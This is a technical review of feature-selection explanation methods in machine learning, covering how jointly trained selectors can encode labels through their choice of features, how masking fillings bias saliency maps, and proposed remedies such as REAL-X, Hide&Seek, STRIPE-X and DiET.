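Networks learn through small changes to their parameters, but a choice of k features can only change in jumps. During training, L2X therefore makes k soft choices. For each one, it adds random noise to the features' scores and converts them into weights, all but one of which are close to 0. Each feature then gets the largest of its k weights. The same feature can be chosen more than once, which leaves fewer than k features. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) gives the example of a film review with fewer than k words. L2X could have kept every word, but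 it left some out, and the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

A fixed k is also awkward when some inputs need more features than others. INVASE, a method by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, gives each feature its own probability of being kept and adds a penalty λ for each feature it keeps. In the notation of Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, it maximises the average of

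log q_pred(y | masked x) − log q_control(y | x) − λ·(number of features kept).

INVASE is trained with actor-critic, a method from reinforcement learning. The selector (the actor) draws a random mask, and training makes that mask more likely if it scored well. The network q_control (the critic) takes the whole input and provides a baseline for the score, which makes the updates less noisy without changing the best solution. The procedure is slow. Ellinson and colleagues needed 1 hour 19 minutes to train INVASE on 10,000 examples and explain another 10,000, compared with 3 seconds for L2X.

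Lei and colleagues had already applied the same idea to words in 2016. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A selector picks words from a text, called a rationale, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The target is the true label. The usual penalty has two parts. One keeps the share of selected words near a chosen level, and the other penalises switches between selected and unselected neighbours, which favours continuous phrases.

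An unselected word can affect the prediction even though the predictor never receives it, because the selector reads the whole text and the word can change which words it picks. Researchers value rationales for seeming to rule out any such influence.

### How one pixel can reveal the class

Suppose half of the photographs in a dataset show a horse, and the colours of the top two corner pixels carry no information about which ones do. The selector receives the whole photograph, so it can learn to recognise horses itself. It can then keep only the top-left pixel if there is a horse and only the top-right pixel if there isn't. The predictor will always be right if it ignores the colour and answers "horse" whenever the remaining pixel is on the left, because the position of that pixel carries 1 bit of information about the label.

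Training rewards this solution. Suppose the 50 pixels of the horse's legs are also enough for perfect predictions. The log loss is zero either way, but the penalty is 50λ for the legs and λ for the corner. Keeping one pixel for "horse" and none for "no horse" lowers the average penalty to λ/2.

The problem comes from an ambiguity in P(Y|x_S). It can mean the probability of Y given the values of the features in S, or the probability given those values and the fact that the selector chose S. A reader of the explanation assumes the first meaning, but joint training optimises the second. The selection is an encoding when the choice of S carries information about the label that the feature values don't.

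Jethani and colleagues prove that the best jointly trained pair keeps at most one feature per input under three conditions: the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept. This is possible because, with D features, D + 1 different masks keep at most one of them, which is enough to identify each class by its own mask. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image and ten classes, so 785 such masks are available and only ten are needed.

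Noisy labels don't prevent encoding, because each mask can stand for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. An MNIST image has 307,721 possible masks with at most two pixels, enough to express very fine differences in confidence.

When Jethani and colleagues limited L2X to one pixel per digit, its predictor still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw all the pixels. But the lemma describes the best possible pair, which training isn't guaranteed to find. INVASE kept mostly the same pixels for every digit. BASE-X, a jointly trained method the team built for comparison, signaled some 1s and 7s by keeping a few pixels or none.

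### Omitting the features that decide which others matter

Jethani and colleagues use a medical example to show a second failure. Troponin is a blood protein that indicates heart injury. For a patient with chest pain and abnormal troponin, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector can keep only the heart scan for the first patient and only the X-ray for the second. The type of image then indicates whether troponin was normal, so the predictor can interpret the image without the troponin result. Omitting troponin lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, even though troponin matters for every patient.

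They call troponin a control flow feature. They prove that the best jointly trained pair omits such features whenever each branch of the decision uses a different set of other features.

Ellinson and colleagues show that the branches don't need different sets. In their café example, temperature affects profit only through whether the day is warm or cold. A selector can keep the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm days, and the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". Together they predict profit as well as a selector and predictor that always keep the temperature, but they use fewer features.

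This construction gives a lower bound on how often leakage can hide such a feature, called a switch feature. Leakage can hide it at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. If 70% of days are warm, temperature can be missing from 70% of the explanations without any loss of accuracy. The bound only shows that such a solution exists. Training may not find it, and other solutions may hide the feature even more often.

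This was tested on artificial data with 11 independent, normally distributed features. The sign of the eleventh, the switch feature, determined which of two formulas generated the label. Both signs are equally likely, so the bound is 50%. INVASE marked the switch feature as important in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%. Across three datasets, INVASE found 83% to 90% of the important features. Adding the switch feature by hand wherever INVASE had missed it would have raised this to at least 99.8%, so INVASE missed almost nothing else. In a separate run, with a correlation of 0.1 between the features, INVASE included the switch feature only 6% of the time, far less often than the bound alone would suggest.

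### Accidental correlations in text rationales

In the horse example, the selector has already learned to recognise the class, but Liu and colleagues argue that an encoding can also start by accident. In an example they admit to cherry-picking, the task was to decide whether a beer review was positive about the beer's appearance, and the selector's whole rationale was a full stop. Full stops carry no information about appearance, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the selector for picking them from positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. A token can therefore be independent of the label in the original texts and still be associated with it in the selected ones.

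Their experiment removed prediction accuracy from the selector's objective, so it chose about 10% of each beer review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was about 58% accurate on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns.

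This is weaker evidence of encoding than it may seem. The first predictor did much worse on validation reviews, as one would expect if it had memorised the training fragments. The 58% may also understate how informative the fragments were, because the second predictor was not trained on fragments. The experiment still shows how easily a predictor can learn accidental patterns, which joint training could then reinforce.

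To counter this, Liu and colleagues train a third network, called an attacker, to pick words from each review that lead the predictor to the wrong class. Full stops occur in all kinds of reviews, so if the predictor treats them as positive, the attacker can find some in a negative review. The predictor then learns to give every class the same probability when it sees the attacker's selection. The team reports better rationales than recent competing methods on six text datasets and two graph datasets. The method may work less well on mixed reviews, which are common. The attacker could pick a complaint about the taste from a review that is positive about the appearance, and the predictor would learn to ignore words that may be informative elsewhere.

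### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning the selector's code. It trains the predictor only on random masks that keep each feature with probability 0.5, whatever the input. The selector learns to choose features from which this predictor can forecast the label, with a penalty for each feature kept. In the horse example, random masks keep the top-left pixel equally often in photographs with and without a horse. The predictor's forecast from that pixel therefore stays at 50%, and the selector gains nothing by choosing it.

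The standard version updates both networks in the same training loop. Training the predictor first is an option, and it gave similar results.

The same idea can be used to test any selector. EVAL-X is a separate predictor, trained on random masks, that is then given the features the selector chose. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
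|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

Under EVAL-X, L2X is about as accurate as always answering "1", the most common digit. Almost all of its apparent success came from the position of the pixel.

On the artificial data with a switch feature, REAL-X always selected that feature. But it also selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on one dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. The team also trained the methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 images by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method's was 2.29. L2X's accuracy on this task fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, barely better than guessing.

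A predictor that has to handle every subset of features is hard to train, because D features have 2^D subsets. With 11 features there are only 2,048, so Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X by training a separate model for each one. The area under the ROC curve differed by at most 0.027, and REAL-X remained the best method. The problem is harder with images. A random mask on MNIST nearly always keeps between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels, so training includes practically no selections of 20 pixels. The predictor therefore has to extrapolate from small selections, which may partly explain a low score.

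### Replacing features with random draws

Hide&Seek, the method by Ellinson and colleagues, keeps joint training but replaces removed features with random values instead of zero. For each feature, it draws a random value from those the feature takes in the dataset and mixes it with the original value according to the mask. A café temperature of 24°C in the predictor's input could then be the real temperature or a random draw. The penalty for keeping features starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so the networks can learn to predict before they have to use fewer features.

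On the three artificial datasets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the important features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were false. REAL-X found 88% to 98%, and 4% to 15% of its selections were false. In the typical run, Hide&Seek identified the switch feature every time. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds for training and explanation, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

Results were less clear on credit card records with strongly correlated features and artificial labels. Hide&Seek had the best balance between finding important features and avoiding false selections on all three tasks with a switch feature, but up to 39% of its selections were false. On one task without a switch feature, it found 67% of the important features, while INVASE found all.

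Random draws make leakage harder but do not rule it out. Hide&Seek draws each replacement feature separately from its marginal distribution, which doesn't preserve correlations between features. Suppose two black-or-white pixels always have the same colour, and neither is related to the label. The selector keeps both pixels for one class but only the first for the other. If the replacement is a fixed grey, the predictor can always tell the classes apart, so it gets 1 bit of information about the label. With a marginal draw, the pixels disagree half the time in the second class and never in the first, so the predictor can still get 0.31 bits. With ten such pairs, it could get 0.99 bits. Photographs contain many pixels that nearly match, although the predictor would first have to learn which ones normally agree.

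Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that leakage would be impossible if the stand-ins were drawn from the conditional distribution given the selected features, but that distribution is hard to estimate. In the example, a stand-in drawn this way would always match the first pixel and carry 0 bits.

But their proof assumes that the set of selected features is fixed, while the selector chooses it after seeing the input. Suppose the label is 0 or 1 and one feature is an unrelated coin flip, also 0 or 1. The selector infers the label from the other features, keeps the coin flip if it matches the label, and otherwise replaces it with a new flip. The predictor then receives a value that matches the label 75% of the time and so carries 0.19 bits about it. Drawing the replacement from the conditional distribution doesn't help, because the coin is independent of the other features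 and its conditional and marginal distributions are the same. Over all inputs, the values even have the same distribution as real coin flips.

Ellinson and colleagues recognise the same difficulty in a variant that uses knockoffs, artificial features designed to be statistically interchangeable with the real ones. The knockoffs and the real features are no longer interchangeable once the selection depends on the data.

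Their tests gave little incentive for this kind of leakage. Keeping the real switch feature adds one unit of penalty, whereas sending the same information through coin flips would mean keeping many irrelevant features. Hide&Seek included the switch feature in more than 99.4% of cases on average, even when the correlation between features was 0.9. A selector would gain more from encoding the answer in a task where the real evidence is spread over hundreds of pixels. On MNIST, the team only inspected the selected patches, which looked reasonable.

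### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 if the method selects exactly v for this input and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for some selections that actually occur, the label y and E_v are dependent given x_v. This means that someone who knows the values of the selected features could predict the label better by also learning that the method chose those features.

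One example uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9. If c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A method shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. Suppose it shows a = 1. Given only that a = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c = 1) and 0.5 (if c = 0). But the choice to show a also reveals that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9, so the selection encodes information about the label beyond the value of a.

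The corner pixels in the horse example also fit the definition, because the choice of corner determines the label even though the pixels' colours leave the forecast at 50%.

In a third kind of encoding, which needs no code, a method selects evidence to support an answer it has already reached from other words. Puli and colleagues imagine film reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The word "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "not great", even though here it describes the day. A method that has classified the whole review as negative may select "terrible" because that word alone best supports the classification.

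A method that doesn't encode has a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". The forecast from the selected values is the same whether or not one takes into account that the method selected them:

p(y | x_v, E_v = 1) = p(y | x_v).

Any feature that led to the selection and would improve the forecast must itself be selected, so the reader doesn't have to wonder what hidden feature was behind the choice. In the coin example, showing c together with a or b meets this requirement.

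A method that does not encode can still select uninformative features, such as the same blank corner pixel every time. It can also leave out informative ones. If two features are copies of each other, a method that always shows only the first does not encode, even though the second is just as informative. The definition applies whether y is the true label or a model's output.

The definition assumes that the method sees only the input. A related problem, label leakage, arises when the method also sees the correct label. IBA's per-image masks have this problem because Schulz and colleagues fitted them to the correct class.

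### Why tests can reward encoding

Many tests of explanations measure how well the selected features predict the label, or how poorly the remaining features predict it. Puli and colleagues prove that several of these tests can give an encoding selection a high score.

ROAR, which removes the highlighted features and trains a new model on the rest, gives the best possible score to the selection that omits c. When c = 1, ROAR removes a and leaves b and c. The label depends only on a in this case, so the new model can do no better than chance even though it still has c. The same happens when c = 0. ROAR therefore doesn't detect that the selection omitted an important feature. As Puli and colleagues describe it, FRESH makes a similar comparison but deletes the selected features instead of masking them, so it has the same problem.

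EVAL-X does better because it scores a selection by its values alone, using the average log-probability of the label given those values. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the highest possible score cannot be an encoding. But reaching that score may take more features than a reader wants to look at, and if the method may select only a few, an encoding can score highest. The table shows the scores for the three coins in nats, where higher is better.

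| Selection | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| a and c if c = 1, otherwise b and c | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b (encoding) | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Among selections of a single coin, EVAL-X ranks the encoding first. REAL-X optimises nearly the same quantity, so it can also choose the encoding. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature on similar artificial data, it chose the same feature as the encoding for at least 80% of inputs. Training the predictor on random masks stops it from learning a code, but the selector still receives the whole input and can use a feature it doesn't show to decide what to show.

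STRIPE-X, the test they propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·φ,

where φ is the average mutual information between the label and E_v, given the selected values. It is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. For the encoding in the table, φ is about 0.10 nats. With α = 20, the value the team used, the penalty is 2.03.

A selection that does not encode scores at least −H(y), the score for guessing from the class frequencies alone. With two equally common classes, this is −0.69. A STRIPE-X score below −H(y) therefore indicates encoding, if the estimates are accurate.

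Another test used images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch determined whether the label came from the top or bottom animal picture. One selection, an encoding, showed the relevant animal but hid the colour. EVAL-X scored it −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the bottom animal. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the encoding −0.87 and always showing the bottom animal −0.61. ROAR gave the encoding the same score as the ideal selection, which showed both the colour and the relevant animal. REAL-X, limited to one patch, selected the encoding for every image.

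Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on the reader's goal. Showing the relevant animal while hiding the colour may be more useful than always showing the bottom picture, which is irrelevant half the time. STRIPE-X is designed to rank every selection that doesn't encode above every one that does, so even a blank corner pixel would rank above the relevant animal. This ranking suits someone who wants to find every feature behind a label better than someone who only wants to see the most relevant part of each image.

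The guarantee also requires α to exceed a threshold that grows as φ shrinks, so no single α works for every encoding. A slight encoding can still pass at α = 20. A larger α would catch more of them but would also magnify errors in the estimate of φ. Estimating φ requires training a model to predict from the selected values, with and without the label, whether the method would have chosen those features. Errors in the EVAL-X part can also inflate the score. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator makes predictions with unwarranted certainty from two features that are pure noise, and an encoding built from those features gets a perfect score.

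### Encoding in a language model's explanations

Language models can explain a classification by listing the words that mattered. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, released in 2024, on artificial film reviews. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, and ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They prompted the model to give the sentiment about the film and list all the words it had based its choice on.

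In a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the ending swapped the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the ending that showed which adjective did. The STRIPE-X score for its five most common selections was −2.78, far below −0.69, so the selections encoded the label.

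The ending plays the same role as troponin in the hospital example. Someone who saw only the selected words could conclude that only the adjectives mattered. Someone who saw the whole review could easily notice the ending, and many people asked to underline the important words might well underline just the adjective. Encoding does more harm when people pass on the selected words without the rest of the text. For example, some researchers train smaller models on explanations written by larger ones, and Puli and colleagues warn that a smaller model could learn to ignore the words the explanations leave out.

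## Does the highlighted region depend on how features are removed?

Every method that hides part of an input has to put something in its place. L2X uses zeros, Hide&Seek uses values from other examples, and IBA uses noise. Leaving a real gap is rarely possible with images, because a convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels. The replacement values can affect the prediction, and then the highlighted region depends on them as well as on the image.

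The problem is easiest to see in methods that edit the pixels of one image and track a trained network's output. These methods are used to find information about that output, not about the true label.

### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up two searches of this kind. For a mask m, let f_c(x; m) be the network's probability for class c after the removal. The deletion search minimises

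λ·Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x; m),

so it looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. The preservation search minimises λ·Σm − f_c(x; m), so it looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the prediction. If either of two monkeys is enough, preservation keeps one and deletion removes both, as with IBA and Inverse IBA.

Anyone can check such a mask by editing the photograph. In a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the other ImageNet pictures in this class and found more spoons than jars, so the model is probably using the spoon as a shortcut.

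They tried three fillings: the average colour, random noise and a heavy blur. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose an image has a black left half (brightness 0) and a white right half (brightness 1), and a network answers "edge" if the brightness of the two halves differs by more than 0.4. The table shows whether the network still answers "edge" when a filling replaces one half.

| Filling | Only left half kept | Only right half kept | Smallest sufficient mask |
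|---|---|---|---|
| Black | no | yes | right half |
| White | yes | no | left half |
| Mid-grey, or a blur over the whole image | yes | yes | either half |
| Random brightness from 0 to 1 | 60% of the time | 60% of the time | both halves, if the answer must survive 90% of the time |

The network, image and prediction are the same in every row. When removed pixels are filled with black, the left half looks unnecessary only because it was already black.

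A generative model could instead fill in the hidden half with whatever usually accompanies the visible one. If white regions in its training data usually have black neighbours, it will restore the edge and either half will be enough for the prediction, but part of the evidence will have come from the generator. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) add in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* that large generative models can have biases and are hard to interpret.

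### Masks that draw patterns

A mask with free values can add patterns to an image as well as remove features. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and the filling has brightness 0.5, the mask can produce any brightness in between, so it can draw a texture on a plain sky. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial patterns, which are small, specially computed changes that flip the network's answer but that people hardly notice. An optimiser that searches for the smallest effective change tends to find such patterns. In one photograph, Fong and Vedaldi's search left a pole in place and drew sharp marks in the sky. In another, it drew swirls along the rim of a cup, even though that mask had to work with all three fillings at once.

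To prevent this, they randomly shift the mask by up to three pixels during the search, so that patterns that need exact alignment stop working. They also optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarge it to the size of the image, and penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring values.

They then simplified the resulting masks into plain regions and applied them to 5,000 images with each filling. The class probability fell quickly with all three, which makes a hidden pattern unlikely. The drop is weaker evidence that the masks found the right region, because removing any region might lower the probability. Comparing different regions gives stronger evidence. Blurring a truck's rear bumper, which a different method had highlighted, raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply.

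The result still depends on λ and on the weight of the smoothness penalty. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that the class score, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so it is unclear what a trade-off between them means. They instead fix the area, at values from 5% to 80% of the image, and search for the smooth mask of that size with the highest class score. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score, which in their experiments was the score of the untouched photograph.

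Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask can reach that score. This holds only for smooth masks and the areas they tried, and only if the optimiser found the best mask for each area. The result also depends on the filling, which is again a blur. In a photograph of a porcupine, the network scored the best 15% of the image, with the rest blurred, higher than the whole photograph. The blurred part may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the blur itself may have raised the score.

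### How a network reacts to the holes

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly removing parts of an image affects a classifier. The researchers divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more patches. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and left out the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. Tokens can be left out because a transformer works on a set of tokens and doesn't need a complete grid.

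The black squares affected the ResNet's predictions. It labelled a flatworm with missing patches as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When half of each image was missing at random, its predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of them had little to do with the original class. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, it was usually to a related class.

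This bias carries over to explanations. LIME queries the network on partly masked copies of an image, so it needs a colour for the masked parts. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight different colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's maps agreed little more than random ones would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour. A more informative test removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. Using the ResNet's own LIME maps to choose the patches changed no more of its predictions than using random maps or the transformer's maps. The transformer's predictions changed clearly more often when its own maps were used than when the others were.

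The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal. Retraining helps separate their effects. A ResNet trained on images with half of the patches blacked out kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, and its own LIME maps outperformed the others. The problem therefore comes largely from unfamiliar holes in the image rather than from convolutional networks themselves. Dropping tokens doesn't completely hide the mask either. Each remaining token includes its position, so the network can still tell which patches are missing, which is enough information for an encoding.

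### Meaningless pixels that keep the prediction

Removing almost all of the input can also leave a network's decision unchanged. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features whose values alone are enough for the same decision. To find them in an image, backward selection repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. Once no pixels are left, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold. The pixels in a subset need not be neighbours.

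In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 1,024-pixel images. They replaced removed pixels with the average over all images. Three networks needed only 22 to 26 pixels on average (2.2% to 2.5% of the image) to stay at least 99% confident, and those pixels look like meaningless specks.

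They then kept the last 5% of pixels in the backward selection, about 51 per image. The table shows the results for the ResNet18 network.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |
| Selected 5% | Full | 20.9% |

Four people classified 19.2% of the images correctly when they saw only a selected 5% of the pixels, and 68.2% when they saw a selected half. Guessing would give 10%.

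Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network confidently assigns a class based on regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. They argue that the specks are real statistical signals in the dataset, because a new network trained only on specks can classify test images from their specks alone.

ImageNet photographs are so large that the original procedure would need about 4 billion passes through the network for each one. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient to remove 100 pixels at a time. The network Inception v3 needed 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and table, and for a panda they included bamboo. The example subsets for a vision transformer also looked meaningless.

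### Artefact, regularity or encoding?

The location of the selected pixels depends partly on the search procedure. In CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for one network, ResNet20, clustered along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues traced this to the way the procedure broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they added a tiny amount of noise to break ties at random, the pixels clustered nearer the centre. The gradient-based version also tended to select pixels near the edges on CIFAR-10. This tendency could affect their ImageNet result, where the same version found pixels concentrated along image borders, which they interpret as reliance on the background. They correctly reply that every subset is sufficient when checked against the network, whichever algorithm found it, but this doesn't show that the network relies on the borders more than on other regions that would also have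 been sufficient.

Photographs clearly contain real regularities too. New Inception networks trained on a random 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph reached 64.5% accuracy on random pixels from new photographs, compared with 71.4% for selected pixels and 77.2% for the original network on full images. A random choice of pixels can't encode the label, so the photographs must contain a lot of redundant information. However, a random tenth of the pixels probably still shows the object coarsely, so this result isn't evidence for strange signals that people can't see.

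The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the choice of pixels can reveal the class. Carter and colleagues ran backward selection on the network's predicted class, which avoids leaking the true label for misclassified images. But ResNet18 predicts the right class about 95% of the time, so the selection can still leak the true label for most images. There are roughly 10^87 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and ten distinguishable kinds of choice would be enough to encode the class.

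They also trained new networks on pixels that a different architecture had chosen. The last three columns give the accuracy of those networks on the chosen pixels of test images.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

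Accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 reaches 92.5% with whole images, but 94.9% with 51 pixels per image selected by ResNet18. Those pixels can't contain more information about the label than the whole image, so the selection probably encodes ResNet18's own prediction.

Carter and colleagues conclude instead from these figures that the subsets contain no features specific to one model. But when they showed pixels chosen using one ResNet18 to networks trained on full images, accuracy was only 26% to 29%, even for a second ResNet18. Networks apparently have to train on the chosen pixels before they can use them, as one would expect if the pixels were a code.

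This isn't proof, because a network trained only on full images is an unreliable test of any masked image. Also, 26% is well above chance, so the pixel values carry some evidence. A network trained on random 5% subsets, like EVAL-X, would be a fairer test. If it classified the selected pixels with about 95% accuracy, the evidence would be in their values. If it stayed near 51%, most of the apparent evidence would come from the selection.

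The size of the subsets is still informative about the networks. At every threshold, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. Removing a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing made the subsets larger. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1 to 3 percentage points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5 to 6 points.

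### Splitting an image into signal and distractor

The retrained ResNet suggests another remedy, which is to keep the filling and change the model. Bhalla and colleagues develop this idea, starting with a definition of what a correct map would show. A mask m(x), with values of 0 or 1, splits each image into a signal, x⊙m(x), and a distractor, x⊙(1 − m(x)), where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The split has to meet three conditions:

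1. p(y | x⊙m(x)) = p(y | x), so the signal gives the same forecast of the label as the full image.
2. p(y | x⊙(1 − m(x))) = p(y), so the distractor doesn't improve on guessing from the class frequencies.
3. m(x) is the smallest mask that meets conditions 1 and 2.

These conditions concern the true label. A mask that keeps everything always meets the first two, so a split always exists. Condition 2 puts all redundant evidence into the signal, including both monkeys. The signal also includes shortcuts, as Bhalla and colleagues note with the example of sand behind a camel. It includes suppressors too, because condition 1 fails without them. This contradicts Bhalla and colleagues' premise that a feature without information about the label can't help to predict it.

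They define the attribution itself in terms of the model f. Given a distribution Q of fillings that depends on neither the image nor the label, it is the smallest mask for which

E_q ‖f(m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙q) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ ε,

where q is a random filling from Q. The output may therefore change by at most ε on average when fillings replace everything outside the mask. A model is Q-robust if no other distribution of fillings would give smaller masks on average.

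Their Theorem 1 connects the two definitions by showing that a Q-robust model's attribution recovers the signal mask if the model is also Bayes-optimal and the dataset has a non-redundant signal. A Bayes-optimal model outputs the true probabilities p(y|x). A signal is non-redundant when the smallest mask that meets condition 1 alone is the same as the smallest one that meets conditions 1 and 2 together.

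Photographs rarely meet the second requirement, because they contain so much redundant evidence that condition 1 alone usually allows a smaller mask. The proof also assumes that pasting another image's distractor into the gap gives a natural image. This fails if the horse stands on the left in one photograph and on the right in another, because the second background has a hole on the right where its horse was removed, and the first horse doesn't fill it.

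### Training a model to ignore erased regions

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) tries to produce a Q-robust model. It starts with a copy f_v of the original network f_b, and with a mask for each training image that keeps every pixel. It then alternates between two steps:

- With f_v fixed, it shrinks the masks by minimising Σm + λ₁·‖f_v(x) − f_v(masked x)‖₁, and rounds them to 0 or 1. Each round removes more pixels.
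- With the masks fixed, it adjusts f_v to minimise ‖f_v(x) − f_v(masked x)‖₁ + λ₂·‖f_b(x) − f_v(x)‖₁. The first term makes the network tolerate the erasure, and the second keeps its outputs close to the original's.

The masks consist of coarse blocks, and the filling is a single colour close to the dataset's average.

Bhalla and colleagues tested DiET with ResNet-18 networks on three datasets. Hard MNIST places a digit at random on a coloured background, along with smaller digits and noise. The second dataset contains chest X-rays that are either normal or show pneumonia, and the team added a barely visible patch of noise to every normal image. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it relied on the patch. The third dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of faces, here labelled by hair colour, and the team made glasses correlate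 with dark hair.

Overlap in the table is the same measure used in the Inverse IBA experiments, applied here to the map and the assumed signal. FullGrad performed best of the four gradient-based methods in the main comparison.

| | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | no known signal |
| Overlap, FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 | no known signal |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | no known signal |
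| Same answer as the original, full images | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Same answer as the original, masked images | 98.7% | 100% | 97.5% |

On CelebA, DiET's maps highlighted glasses for dark hair and the hair itself for blonde hair. For grey hair, they also highlighted wrinkles and bow ties, which the team hadn't planted. DiET also held up when the team trained networks so that their gradients misleadingly pointed to the top-left corner of every image. On the X-rays, its overlap was still 0.631 for these networks, while no gradient-based method exceeded 0.004.

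It is less clear that robustness explains these gains. Erasing everything except the assumed signal in the X-rays changed the original network's output by only 0.0032, compared with 0.0009 for the DiET network. Grad-CAM missed the patch completely even though the erasure hardly affected the original network, so DiET's search for a small sufficient mask may have helped more than its retraining. On Hard MNIST, the gap between the two networks was larger, with changes of 0.107 for the original and 0.027 for DiET.

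The X-ray signal also doesn't fit the definition. The lungs show signs of pneumonia too, so the image outside the patch is not a distractor under condition 2. This network uses the patch, which is only part of what predicts the label. Bhalla and colleagues expect accurate models to be sensitive to all the informative parts of an image, but this network is a counterexample with 100% accuracy.

### Does the definition rule out encoding?

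A mask that depends on the image can meet condition 1 by encoding the label, as the choice of corner pixel did in the horse example. Condition 2 excludes that mask because the distractor would be the whole photograph minus one pixel, which would still show the horse.

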